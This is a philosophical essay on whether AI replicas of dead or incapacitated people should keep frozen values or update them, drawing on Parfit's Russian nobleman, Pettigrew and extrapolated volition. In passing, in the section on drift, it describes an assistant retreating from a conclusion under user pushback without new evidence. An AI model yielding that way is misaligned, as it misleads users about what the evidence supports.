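# Frozen or Changing Values in AI Systems Built to Represent One Person Indefinitely

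## What it means for an AI to represent one person for decades

A replica is an AI system that answers or acts as one real person, or on that person's behalf. While the person is alive and well, they can review and correct what the system writes. Death ends that, and so can dementia or a brain injury. The replica then depends on an archive (the person's letters, recordings, messages, interviews and instructions) and an underlying model, the general language model that turns the archive into answers. The best-known systems of this kind are griefbots, chatbots that imitate a dead person, mainly for bereaved users. A replica can outlast the person by decades, so whoever runs it has to decide whether its values should stay as the person recorded them or change as the person plausibly would have changed them.

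A hypothetical case shows how much the answers can differ. A woman dies in 2026 and leaves a large archive. She refused meat all her adult life because she thought it wrong to rear and kill animals for food. But she ate fish without qualms, and in one letter she called them cold creatures that nobody need lose sleep over. In 2066 her grandson, planning a family dinner, asks her replica whether she would choose farmed trout or chicken grown from cells in a tank, without killing any birds.

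The makers of a frozen replica intend its values to stay as they were on a fixed date, here the day she died. It answers "the trout" because she ate fish but not chicken.

The makers could instead aim at a predicted update, a revision towards what she would probably have come to value, for good reasons or bad ones. Suppose that by 2066 most people who once shared her scruples had dropped them, mainly because their children cooked meat and refusing it was awkward. She would probably have dropped them too. On that evidence, either dish would be acceptable, and so would an ordinary roast chicken.

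An idealised update aims at what she would value with better information and more reflection. If someone had pressed her to explain why a trout counts for less than a hen, she might have found no explanation and given up the exception. In that case, the answer is the chicken from the tank and no trout. But she might also have found an explanation, so an idealised answer is only as reliable as the guess about where her reflection would have ended. Deliberately making either kind of revision turns the system into an updated replica.

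### New facts and new values

The frozen answer was too hasty, because her objection was to rearing and killing animals, and growing meat in a tank involves neither. A replica that kept her values exactly as she held them, but knew how the meat is made, would tell the grandson that both dishes are fine. Its answer on chicken would change from no to yes without any change in her values. Instructions to freeze a replica therefore need to specify what to freeze, such as her stated rule about chicken or the concern behind it.

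We can think of a verdict as the output of a function that the underlying model computes from the facts, the person's values and the case at hand. The tank changes the facts. Her basic values would change if she stopped caring about hens, or began to care about trout as well. Replacing the underlying model changes none of these inputs, but it can still change the verdict, because another model may interpret the same letters differently.

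Some new cases require judgement even when the facts and the values are both known. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) imagine an Orthodox Jew debating with replicas of dead Talmudic scholars whether Jewish dietary law permits lab-grown pork. Even if a scholar's commitment to that law is beyond doubt and a biologist explains every step of the process, someone still has to decide whether flesh grown from a pig's cell counts as pig. A scholar who never considered the question left no ruling on it.

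American constitutional lawyers face a similar problem. Originalists hold that a constitutional clause keeps the meaning it had when it was framed and ratified. In *The Fixation Thesis*, Solum (2015) compares the text to a thirteenth-century letter, which a reader can understand only by knowing what its words meant at the time. He separates this claim from the Constraint Principle, which holds that the original meaning ought to constrain judges and officials. The same distinction applies to replicas. People who want to update the grandmother's replica can accept that what she meant by "meat" depends on the English of her lifetime, and still deny that her meaning should govern a dinner in 2066.

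A judge who accepts both of Solum's claims can still reach a new result. In the nineteenth-century case *Bradwell v. Illinois*, the US Supreme Court upheld Myra Bradwell's exclusion from the Illinois bar because she was a woman. Dorf on Law's *Foolish Fixations and Useless Originalism* (2025) quotes Solum's argument that justices who believed women incapable of legal work could have reconciled that ruling with the Fourteenth Amendment, but that the same fixed meaning requires the opposite ruling given true beliefs about women's abilities. The post objects that once judges may discard old applications because beliefs about facts have changed, they can bring in their own modern values, and the fixed meaning no longer restrains them.

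That objection is strong when the text is as vague as "equal protection" and weaker when the new fact is as plain as how a tank works. Many cases fall between these. Experiments could support the claim that fish feel pain. But a replica that refuses trout because "everyone now accepts that fish matter" has acquired a value, even though that sentence also looks like a factual claim. Keeping the values and updating the facts is therefore a coherent policy, but it gives considerable power to whoever writes the list of facts.

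### Static and evolving ghosts

Morris and Brubaker, researchers in human-computer interaction, call a replica of a dead person a generative ghost if it can produce new material in character. Many older griefbots only repeated what the person had left behind. Someone could ask a generative ghost about an election held after the person's death and get an answer in that person's manner. One design choice they list is the cutoff date, which separates static ghosts from evolving ones. A static ghost develops no new interests, skills or other characteristics after the death, while an evolving ghost may, and in time it can diverge substantially from the person it represents.

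Their example is a parent who has an AI ghost made of a dead child. A static ghost would always keep a young child's diction and maturity, while an evolving one might "age", in real time or on some other schedule. Both options are uncomfortable. The static version matches the child on the last day of the record, but a living child would have kept changing. The ageing version needs adult opinions, and a young child's archive contains almost no evidence of what those would have been. They would have to come from the parent's hopes or from what the underlying model has absorbed about people in general.

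Morris and Brubaker also distinguish ageing from two other kinds of change. Relatives may find more material about the person, or the makers may let in news of the world and the family, such as an election or a wedding. If the grandson finds a letter from 2025 in which his grandmother confesses to doubts about trout, the replica should change even under the strictest freeze, because the letter corrects the record of what she valued. News of a wedding requires no change in her values. A single setting with the options "static" and "evolving" would not distinguish these kinds of change.

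Some ethicists support a strict setting. Spitale and Germani (2025) argue in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* that a ghost should preserve the dead person rather than reinvent them. It should not simulate new memories or evolve beyond the boundaries the person set. This would still allow a replica to change if the person had asked for that while alive. It also assumes that the archive covers the person's views up to death, which one of their own examples puts in doubt. In 2025 the family of Chris Pelkey, the victim of a road-rage killing, used AI to make a video of him addressing his killer with forgiving words at the sentencing in Arizona. Spitale and Germani object that the experience of dying could have changed Pelkey's outlook, and that no dataset can contain that experience. The same objection applies to frozen replicas generally, because their values are fixed at the date of the last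 good evidence, which may be years before the person reached their last settled view.

For replicas of living people, often called digital twins, the pressure is instead to change. *AI YOU Town* (2026) contrasts digital twins with simulations of fictional or public characters, which treat traits as largely fixed, and says that a twin of a real individual must model preferences that evolve. It is easier to require this while the person is still producing messages that can show the model to be wrong.

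### Where a replica's values sit

Whether anyone can freeze or update a value depends on where the system stores it. The simplest griefbots avoid the problem. The "Fredbot" made by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, replies only with exact quotations from his dead father's papers. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) names three common methods for systems that compose new sentences, and developers often combine them.

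Prompting gives the underlying model written material each time it answers. The material may be a description of the person, a list of rules or raw testimony. Wellyanto and colleagues describe one research team that supplied two hours of interview transcripts. The values are written in text that anyone with access can read, and editing a line can change the replica.

Retrieval keeps the archive outside the prompt and fetches pieces of it as needed. *InterviewSim* (2026) tests a version that converts each question into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, compares that list with those for questions the person has already answered, and places the closest matches and their answers in the prompt. The person's values are then represented partly by the passages and partly by the rule that selects them. The grandson's question might retrieve every remark about chicken but miss the one letter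 that explains why she would not eat it. A hybrid version in *InterviewSim* also includes the most recent answers, whatever their topic, which gives some extra weight to the person's later self.

Fine-tuning trains the underlying model further on the person's own words. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) explains that instructions condition a system at the time of use, while fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The parameters don't store the person's values as readable sentences, so a developer who wants to revise one value has to train the model again, which may change others.

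*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on ten years of one volunteer's private messages, 72,652 in all. Seven acquaintances ranked candidate replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Fine-tuning helped most with the style of everyday chat, while retrieval and related memory systems helped more with opinions and preferences. Combining methods worked best, though the volunteer's real replies still ranked first. The replica improved as the researchers extended the archive back to about eight years, then levelled off and slipped slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages reflected habits the volunteer had outgrown. The study covered only one person, and this last result measured overlap in wording, so it is limited as direct evidence about values. Still, an archive that spans decades probably shows its author at several different stages,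 and someone who wants a frozen replica has to choose among them.

Such tests measure fidelity, or how closely a replica's answers match what the person said or would have said at the fixed date. Fidelity can be high over a short conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues used prompting and retrieval to build a replica of one coauthor, then asked friends and colleagues to pick out the real person. They chose the replica over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the coauthor over the replica in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither figure differs reliably from chance. But even a perfect score would not settle the dinner question, because the dispute is over whether the 2026 answer is the right one to give.

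All these methods depend on an underlying model that has its own tendencies. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins stay too close to that model and rely too heavily on demographic information, even when researchers supply rich detail about the individual. Index on Censorship's *do the dead have free expression* (2025) warns that a model's content moderation could water down the views of a dead person, who would have no redress. A developer also can't fix a twin at one point in time by writing a date into the prompt. The models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) mostly recognised the date they were given but gave it little weight when answering as a particular person.

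Over forty years the provider will almost certainly replace the model, probably many times, so keeping the archive unchanged does little to guarantee that the replica stays the same. A person who helped build the replica before dying may not have agreed to these replacements. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *Beloved Afterlives* that taking part in the original project does not settle whether later model changes fall within its scope.

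### Updating and drift

An updated replica changes because somebody decides it should, and that decision can follow a procedure. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), a design for artificial characters that develop over time, calls for a process that identifies which events justify a lasting change, checks whether the revision is eligible, tests the resulting behaviour and only then activates the new version, with a record of the evidence.

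Drift is change in a replica's values that nobody chose. A new underlying model can cause it, and so can the people who talk to the replica. *Remember You* (2026), a study of griefbot users, notes that a bot's perceived personality may evolve through continued conversation with them. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) gives a small example from ordinary assistants. An assistant says the evidence supports a conclusion, but when the user pushes back, it suggests that there are debates, although there is no new evidence.

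Many authors use "drift" more loosely. EA Forum's *value drift* entry covers any change in the values of an individual or a community, and notes that the change can be desirable because people may become wiser. LessWrong's *value drift* entry says only that the changes are often unintended. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) uses "intent drift" for users deliberately revising their own requests. *MicroVerse* (2026) applies "identity drift" to revisions that simulated agents write into their own profiles. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) defines value drift purely as a measured shift between a character's position in its first two conversations and its position over the whole history.

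In the looser sense of "drift", a replica may have drifted whether or not anything went wrong. Suppose the grandmother's replica recommends roast chicken in 2066. The family may have authorised a predicted update after looking at how her contemporaries changed, or the provider may have switched to a model that recommends meat more readily. The grandson sees the same recommendation either way, and he can tell which happened only if someone has kept a record of the decisions.

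### Misapplied views and borrowed ones

*A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) describes a dilemma for designers of artificial characters, in which too little continuity produces identity drift and too little capacity to change produces "self-locking". For a replica of a real person, more is at stake than a consistent character, because its answers go out under that person's name.

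The worry about a frozen replica is that it applies old views where they no longer fit, which can happen in two ways that are easy to confuse. Refusing the tank chicken is a mistake by the grandmother's own standards, and better information would correct it. Serving the trout may apply her standards correctly. The objection is then that she would have outgrown them, and more facts about tanks can't settle that. On a larger scale, Morris and Brubaker warn that culture and the economy could stagnate if ghosts do much of a society's work and stay anchored to the ideas or values of the past. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) asks whether people today would want the world run on the prejudices of past centuries. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which one set of values keeps control and nobody can realistically change it.

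An updated replica invites the opposite complaint, that it attributes other people's views to the dead person. The Prindle Institute's *Resurrection Through Chatbot?* warns that a bot may take on commitments or express values that the living person never had. Shi and DiFranzo discuss a dead adviser whose admirers still consult him through AI, and observe that updating the persona gives living people control over what he appears to recommend. If the grandson likes roast chicken and also chooses which of his grandmother's contemporaries count as evidence of how she would have changed, he can make her replica approve of his eating it.

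Mistakes of this second kind are harder to catch. Anyone can compare a frozen replica's answer with a dated letter, but no letter records what the grandmother would have thought at a hundred and ten. But freezing offers only partial protection, because the underlying model fills the gaps in her letters with opinions learned from other people.

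## Parfit's Russian nobleman: does an earlier self have authority over a later one?

Freezing a replica means treating what someone valued on one date as final. People rarely treat the values of the living this way. If the grandmother had lived to 2066 and started eating roast chicken, her family probably wouldn't have refused to serve it to her because of her old letters. But the philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which an earlier self does seem to overrule a later one. He first described it in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and again, with small changes, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

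A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, asks her to revoke the document, and declares that he releases her from the promise.

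### Why she might think she is still bound

Ordinarily, the person who receives a promise can cancel it, but Parfit allows for exceptions. If you promise never to give me cigarettes, my begging for one does not release you, because addiction clouds my judgement. This exception does not cover the middle-aged husband, who is of sound mind.

Wording the promise to rule out a release doesn't help either. Parfit imagines a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit thinks most of us likewise believe that the person to whom we made a promise can waive it, whatever its content.

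A wife who accepts all this can still believe that she is bound only if she thinks that the man now asking is, in some sense, not the man she made her promise to. In her view, she promised the young socialist, and he is gone. If we promise a man to help his children and he then dies, nobody can release us from the promise, and she may see hers in the same way.

Her belief depends on a view of personal identity. On what Parfit called the Simple View in 1973, identity is a deep further fact that holds completely or not at all, so the husband at fifty is the man she made the promise to and can release her from it. On the Complex View, a person's survival, like a nation's, consists only in certain continuities. Psychological continuity is built from direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or an intention and the later act. Connectedness, Parfit's term for having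 these links, comes in degrees. When it is weak enough, we can speak of an earlier self, much as historians divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

Parfit says the Complex View makes the wife's belief more plausible but does not entail it. He later added that talk of successive selves suits only sharp breaks. Many people lose their ideals gradually, so it would not fit them. There is also no fixed criterion for when a new self begins, so a bank robber could blame the morning's robbery on a past self. Parfit replies that the robber may be insincere, and that others may know it, whereas the wife sincerely believes that the man she married no longer exists.

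The case may persuade us partly because we sympathize with the young man. In the 1973 version he calls the husband he might become his "later self", and in the 1984 version his "corrupted later self". But the reasoning about promises doesn't require him to be right. If he had been a reactionary who made his wife promise never to let the peasants have an acre, and had grown kinder with age, his claim on her would be exactly as strong.

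### The case for letting people revise

The opposing view is that living people may always revise their values. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide something for himself partly because of what he wanted ten years ago. Parfit wanted above all to be a poet when he was young, and Richard Hare, another philosopher, wanted to drive trains as a small boy. Neither man seems to have owed his younger self a change of career.

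Feinberg argues in *Harm and Self-Interest* that we have a stake in our ultimate goals because we want to achieve them, so our interests change when our wants do. By that standard, the middle-aged nobleman no longer has an interest in giving the land away. Franklin-Hall (2024) notes in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that when we decide what is best for others, we don't ordinarily consider what they used to care about. Dementia makes this practice harder to defend, and Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser reached opposite conclusions about it.

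In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) explains that our ideals are typically not conditional on our continuing to hold them. He now wants to be honest in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares. So we often can't remove the conflict by saying that the young man wanted to give the land away only if he would still want to when the time came.

Bykvist's main subject is how to compare lives when each would change what the person prefers. Imagine someone who, leading life A, would rate it at 0 and life B at −2. Leading life B, the same person would rate A at 8 and B at 6. The person prefers A whichever life is actual, but B is the only one they would feel positive about while living it. Bykvist concludes that how good a life is for you depends on your attitude toward it while living it, not on the view you would take of it while leading a different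 one. His model assumes that attitudes stay constant within each life, so it can't be used to decide between the nobleman at twenty-five and at fifty. The model matters more for replicas, as we will see.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects the choice between obeying the past and ignoring it. He treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The value of an option is then a weighted average of the values that these selves assign to it:

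V(option) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃, where the weights add up to 1.

One of his characters, Aneri, is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and a police officer. Conservation work is worth 6 to her at every stage. Police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves, but the job would change her, and her later self would value it at 18. If all three selves get equal weight, the police career scores (2 + 2 + 18) ÷ 3, or about 7.3, and she should join the police. If her future police self gets less than a quarter of the weight, she should choose conservation.

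Pettigrew doubts that it is reasonable to give all of one's selves equal weight, because doing so favors adopting whatever values are easiest to satisfy. It can even favor learning to like an oppressive society over trying to reform it. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values. Another character, Fernando, can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension payments to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. On Pettigrew's suggestion, Fernando should sign, and by the same reasoning so should the young nobleman.

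But the rule gives a different result twenty-five years later. The middle-aged man is then the present self, and he may discount the young socialist's values because they are distant. So Pettigrew's theory can support both signing the document and later wanting to revoke it, which means it gives the earlier self no lasting authority.

Pettigrew argues that some past selves have a claim of another kind, because a present self that has justly benefited from a past self's sacrifices ought to give that self's preferences some weight. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up evenings with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and turned to physics, and her earlier studying helped her win a university place. Parfit's story mentions no such sacrifice by the young man.

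All these calculations require some idea of what a later self will value. L. A. Paul, a philosopher who works on transformative experience, objects that we can never adequately predict how such an experience would change our outlook. Pettigrew has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He has watched some friends' values change when they became parents, and knows only that his own might change too.

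### A person with no later self

Suppose the grandmother had made her daughter promise that nobody would ever update her replica. While she lived, she could have withdrawn the request, and on the ordinary view of promises her daughter would then have been released. The possibility of withdrawal is the strongest argument against holding anyone to an old instruction, but it no longer applies after her death, because there is no older woman whose present wishes the instruction would override. Brandt was puzzled about wants that people had dropped, but the grandmother never dropped hers.

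Her death also removes the only person who could have released the daughter. If Parfit's general dies in the night, his troops still have the order to attack, however bad it looks by morning. His death doesn't make the order any wiser, but he can no longer countermand it. Armies avoid this problem by having a second-in-command. Similarly, a represented person can, while still competent, name someone who may approve changes, much as the nobleman gave his wife a veto over one document. Without such an arrangement, whoever updates a replica acts on their own authority.

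Parfit would not have dismissed outright the idea that a replica could release the daughter from her promise. He held that psychological continuity matters even when it has an abnormal cause, and that his relation to an exact replica produced by teletransportation would be as good as ordinary survival. But a griefbot assembled from letters falls far short of an exact replica. It can imitate how its subject's character showed itself, but producing text about a childhood summer is not the same as remembering one. And if the grandson has the replica updated and it then tells the daughter to forget her promise, the release comes from the grandson.

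Guessing that the grandmother would have released her daughter from the promise by now does not cancel it, though a defender of predicted updates might appeal to such a guess. Bykvist reaches a similar conclusion about well-being rather than promises. On his account, what she would have felt at a hundred and ten, in a life she never led, has no bearing on how good her actual life was. Appealing to what she would have thought with full information doesn't avoid the difficulty, since Bykvist sees no guarantee that a person's possible selves would agree even then.

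The nobleman's case still supports freezing less than it first appears to. He asked for the promise, whereas most people leave no instructions about updates. His wife can keep her word by withholding one signature, but a replica has to keep answering questions nobody foresaw, such as the one about chicken grown in a tank. He also singled out the ideals he regarded as essential. By his standard, a replica that had lost his socialism would not be him, and running it under his name would be misleading. The grandmother might have spoken that way about rearing and killing animals, but she never did about fish.

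An AI that defers to an earlier self must also choose which one. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. On Pettigrew's reading, Bill's values have not changed, and he is tempted to act against them out of fear. Brenda, also an atheist, does change her values when she converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she too asks for a priest. Both archives might end with the same request, so freezing their values at the last entry would be right for Brenda but wrong for Bill.

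### Whether the dead can have a claim

All of this assumes that the daughter can owe something to a woman who no longer exists. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2026) regards the argument from unfelt harm as the most important argument that later events can be bad for the dead. A man's friends might betray him and mock him behind his back without his ever finding out. If this is bad for him, something can be bad for a person without affecting their experience. Then it may also be bad for Zed, who wanted to be cremated, if his family buries him.

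The obvious objection is that the betrayed man exists and Zed does not. Feinberg's early answer, quoted in *The interests of the dead* (2006), was that some of a person's interests survive death, as the debts and claims of an estate do. Critics replied that these interests would then belong to nobody. Feinberg and George Pitcher later argued that the victim is the living person before death. On their view, if the daughter breaks her promise in 2066, the woman who cared about it in 2026 is worse off. Defenders deny that the later event causes a change in the past. They say it only makes it true that her hopes were going to fail all along.

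Taylor, in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, rejects all of this. He argues that nobody can harm the dead, because events after people's deaths cannot affect them, and he extends the argument to deny that anyone can wrong them. Sceptics can still explain why we honour wills. Living people want to be able to protect their families after they die, and the practice reassures them. On this view, a promise to freeze a replica would matter because it reassures people who are recording their archives now. If a society later relaxed the rule, it would not wrong the grandmother.

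There is a position between these. Heathwood points out that failing to cremate Zed might wrong him, by breaking a promise to him or violating his rights, without harming him. That would be enough to bind the daughter, though a sceptic can object that a person must exist to be wronged.

Parfit's own views seem to cause trouble here, because he held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the apparent consequence that events after our death cannot harm us, since by then we have only past desires. Luper replies in *Past Desires and the Dead* that the argument equivocates and does not commit Parfit to indifference about what happens to our desires after we die. In any case, people who stop caring because they die differ from people who stop caring because they change their minds, and the grandmother died without changing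 her mind about meat.

If the dead have interests, they don't have an interest in every opinion they recorded. For Feinberg, an interest required a fairly deep-rooted and stable want that the person could reasonably hope to see fulfilled and could influence by their efforts. A lifelong refusal to eat meat might meet that test, but one remark about trout would not. He also counted an interest in having others think of us in certain ways, which a replica could set back by recommending roast chicken in her name. But some people want their values to change. Pettigrew's Giang, who values seriousness in everything, would like to care a little more about frivolity, so a strict freeze would go against what Giang wants.

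Even a binding claim need not be decisive. In Pettigrew's example, Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university. Her dead grandmother, who gave up painting and country walks to teach her, wanted her to go. Pettigrew thinks Roshni may let that wish tip the balance, and that she must give it some weight if her grandmother made a genuine sacrifice and the benefit was just. The grandson in 2066 could treat a frozen replica in the same way, as a record of what his grandmother cared about, and still cook what he likes. The nobleman's document is different because it gives away the land whatever anyone now thinks. A frozen replica becomes more like that document the more its answers decide things for other people.

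## Extrapolated volition: updating to what the person would have wanted

A family that wants to update the grandmother's replica without simply making it agree with them needs a rule for doing so. One well-known candidate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on a different problem, which was what goal to give a machine far more capable than people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the machine should do what humanity would want under better conditions. The proposal rests on an account of what one person wants, and a replica could use that account without the rest.

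Yudkowsky's first example is a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have B, because he wanted the diamond and would have asked for B if he had known.

Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The boxes illustrate knowing more. Thinking faster covers conclusions a person would reach with extra time. For example, someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might think of a much simpler method after another week and prefer it.

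The last condition is more contentious. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's extrapolated volition.

He adds that people develop among other people, so the extrapolation should not describe someone who made every decision in isolation. For a replica, this means someone must choose which friends and opponents to simulate along with the person.

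Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, includes perfect self-knowledge and better self-control in the extrapolation. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* goes further and treats extrapolation as an account of what we mean when we ask what is right. The family can ask what the grandmother would have wanted without accepting that the answer makes anything right.

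### From ideal advisers to a procedure

Philosophers had developed a similar idea earlier. Richard Brandt doubted that old wants should count in present decisions. In 1979 he defended a form of utilitarianism that measures utility by the satisfaction of the desires a person would have if fully informed. In *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post on Brandt's critics, gwern notes that this theory resembles Yudkowsky's proposal. *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) repeats a case from Bernard Williams that shows the motive for such theories. A man wants to drink a glass of what he thinks is gin but is actually petrol, and it seems wrong to say that he has a reason to drink it.

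But a fully informed self may want things that are no use to the actual one. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving complicated theorems. The labourer would gain nothing from attempting one. Peter Railton's 1986 version of the theory avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. A person's good is what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's circumstances. Philosophers call such views ideal-adviser theories. Muehlhauser and a co-author later recommended the broader family of ideal-preference theories as a promising basis for machine ethics.

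Yudkowsky and Railton were not writing about replicas, but their ideas suggest a procedure that the operators of one could follow:

1. Write down the person's recorded view on the question, with its date and the reasons they gave for it.
2. Separate what the person wanted from their beliefs about how to get it, and correct the beliefs.
3. Work out the consequences and contradictions that the person would have noticed with more time.
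4. Make the changes that the person wanted to make in their own character, using only wishes they recorded.
5. Ask what the resulting adviser would want the actual person to want, rather than what the adviser would enjoy.
6. Repeat the exercise with the facts, arguments and experiences in different orders, and compare the answers.
7. Revise the replica only where the answers agree and the person would have accepted the explanation. Otherwise keep the recorded answer and mark the question as open.

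For the grandmother, the second step settles the question of the tank chicken, and the third casts doubt on her exception for trout. The fourth step changes nothing unless her letters show that she wanted to be, say, more consistent or less squeamish.

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures for the final comparison. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a short-distance result once they heard the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

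He thinks that people helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. The grandmother is dead and cannot disagree, so her replica lacks the check that makes everyday extrapolation tolerable. This is a reason for the replica to extrapolate only a short way from the values she held.

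The family also has only letters and recordings to work from, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a machine that might have a complete readout of Fred's brain. He warns that calling a process extrapolation doesn't make it one. Somebody could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and call the result Fred's volition. An underlying model that reflects "as the grandmother" could fail less obviously, by producing its own moral opinions in her style.

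### Whether one adviser can judge every life

The philosophers Connie Rosati and David Sobel criticized ideal-adviser theories in the mid-1990s. Both doubted that one mind could take in all the lives it would have to compare.

Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing either life means cultivating certain sensibilities or stifling them, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach does not change your tastes. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

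Sobel asks how the adviser would get its knowledge. On gwern's reconstruction, an adviser that lives the lives itself has two options. It can remember each life as it moves on to the next, but then it knows too much to experience the next one as the actual person would. Or it can forget each life before starting another, but then it produces a series of separate verdicts that may contradict each other.

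Defenders mostly reply that the critics ask too much. Norlin says Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible, and that Rosati might accept an adviser who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. In gwern's view, Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never err, and that standard would rule out any ethical theory. The post also describes two theses that defend the approach. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa denies that judging a life requires adopting its point of view.

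These replies work for the dinner case, which doesn't require comparing every life the grandmother might have led. They are less convincing when the update would remake the person. Suppose a devout man's relatives want his replica to say what he would have thought of his church after losing his faith. An adviser who shares his devotion may not appreciate life without it, while one who has lost it may no longer see what the man valued in the church.

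Rosati also objects that people may have no reason to listen to their ideal advisers. Take a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to her friends, but the woman herself may lack empathy and not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self recommends it. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen. If she is proud of her candour, she may have no such reason, and a replica that apologises on her behalf misrepresents her.

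Shemmer raises a related case, in which the fully informed self converts to a religion, a step the evidence permits but does not require. The informed self then wants the actual person to convert too, though converting would be unreasonable from that person's standpoint. To fix this, Shemmer allows only advice that the informed self could justify to the actual person, or at least to someone the person had reason to trust.

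This restriction is severe because it excludes advice that rests only on having had an experience. For example, an informed self who has tasted vanilla ice cream cannot justify recommending it to someone who has tasted only chocolate. Shemmer concludes that the repaired theory leaves out part of what we ordinarily think is good for people. But a replica's job is to speak in a person's name, which is narrower than promoting their good. It seems right that it should not announce a change of mind that nobody could have justified to that person.

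David Enoch, whom gwern's post quotes, questions why we should idealise a person's attitudes at all. We make sure a watch has a good battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. So if a person's attitudes determine what is good for them, it is unclear why those attitudes need correcting. The grandmother's case suggests a partial answer. She thought that rearing and killing animals was wrong, and presumably she wanted to be right about it, so correcting her would give her something she wanted. Her dislike of aniseed would not need correcting in this way.

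### The same experiences in a different order

A person may have more than one possible adviser, even if each is perfectly competent. Horne describes Greenie, who wants the usual good things in life and, very strongly, to protect the environment. With full information, she might become a marine biologist, a green-technology banker or a violent eco-terrorist. Each of these versions of her could have consistent values that developed from her present ones, and some of them would despise each other.

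Changing the order of one person's experiences can produce several different advisers. Suppose the grandmother's doubts about trout had led her, by the end, to give a trout's suffering 0.4 times the weight she gave a hen's, and that she would have stopped eating trout at 0.5. Now suppose she has two more experiences.

In one, she spends an afternoon at a trout farm while the workers kill the fish. If the weight is at least 0.3 beforehand, she watches the fish closely and the weight rises by 0.4. If it is lower, she sees only people doing a job and the weight doesn't change. In the other, she falls ill in a fishing village, and the families there nurse her through the winter. If the weight is below 0.7 beforehand, she comes to see fish as the families do and the weight halves. If it is 0.7 or more, she is still grateful to them, but the weight doesn't change.

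| Order | Start | After the first experience | After the second | Eats trout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, then village | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| Village, then farm | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but the result requires only that the first experience affects how she responds to the second. Both women have seen the same things, and neither has made an error of fact or logic. The first can say that gratitude blinded the second, who can reply that one upsetting afternoon made the first sentimental. More information about farms and villages won't show which of them is right.

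One reply is that a fully informed person would also know how the order of her experiences affected her. Each woman could learn that she would have reached a different view if she had experienced the village and the farm in the opposite order. This might make both less confident, and they might end up agreeing. They might also still disagree, because each could conclude that she was lucky to have had the experiences in the right order.

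A better reply is to keep only what all reasonable paths share. Both women still object to killing hens and neither objects to growing meat in a tank, so the replica can recommend the tank chicken without deciding about trout. Yudkowsky is similarly cautious and would let uncertain extrapolations prevent things more readily than promote them. An 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't grasp, would be a good reason not to destroy any but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. The method works at this dinner because both women would accept the chicken, but it would give no answer if trout were the only food in the house.

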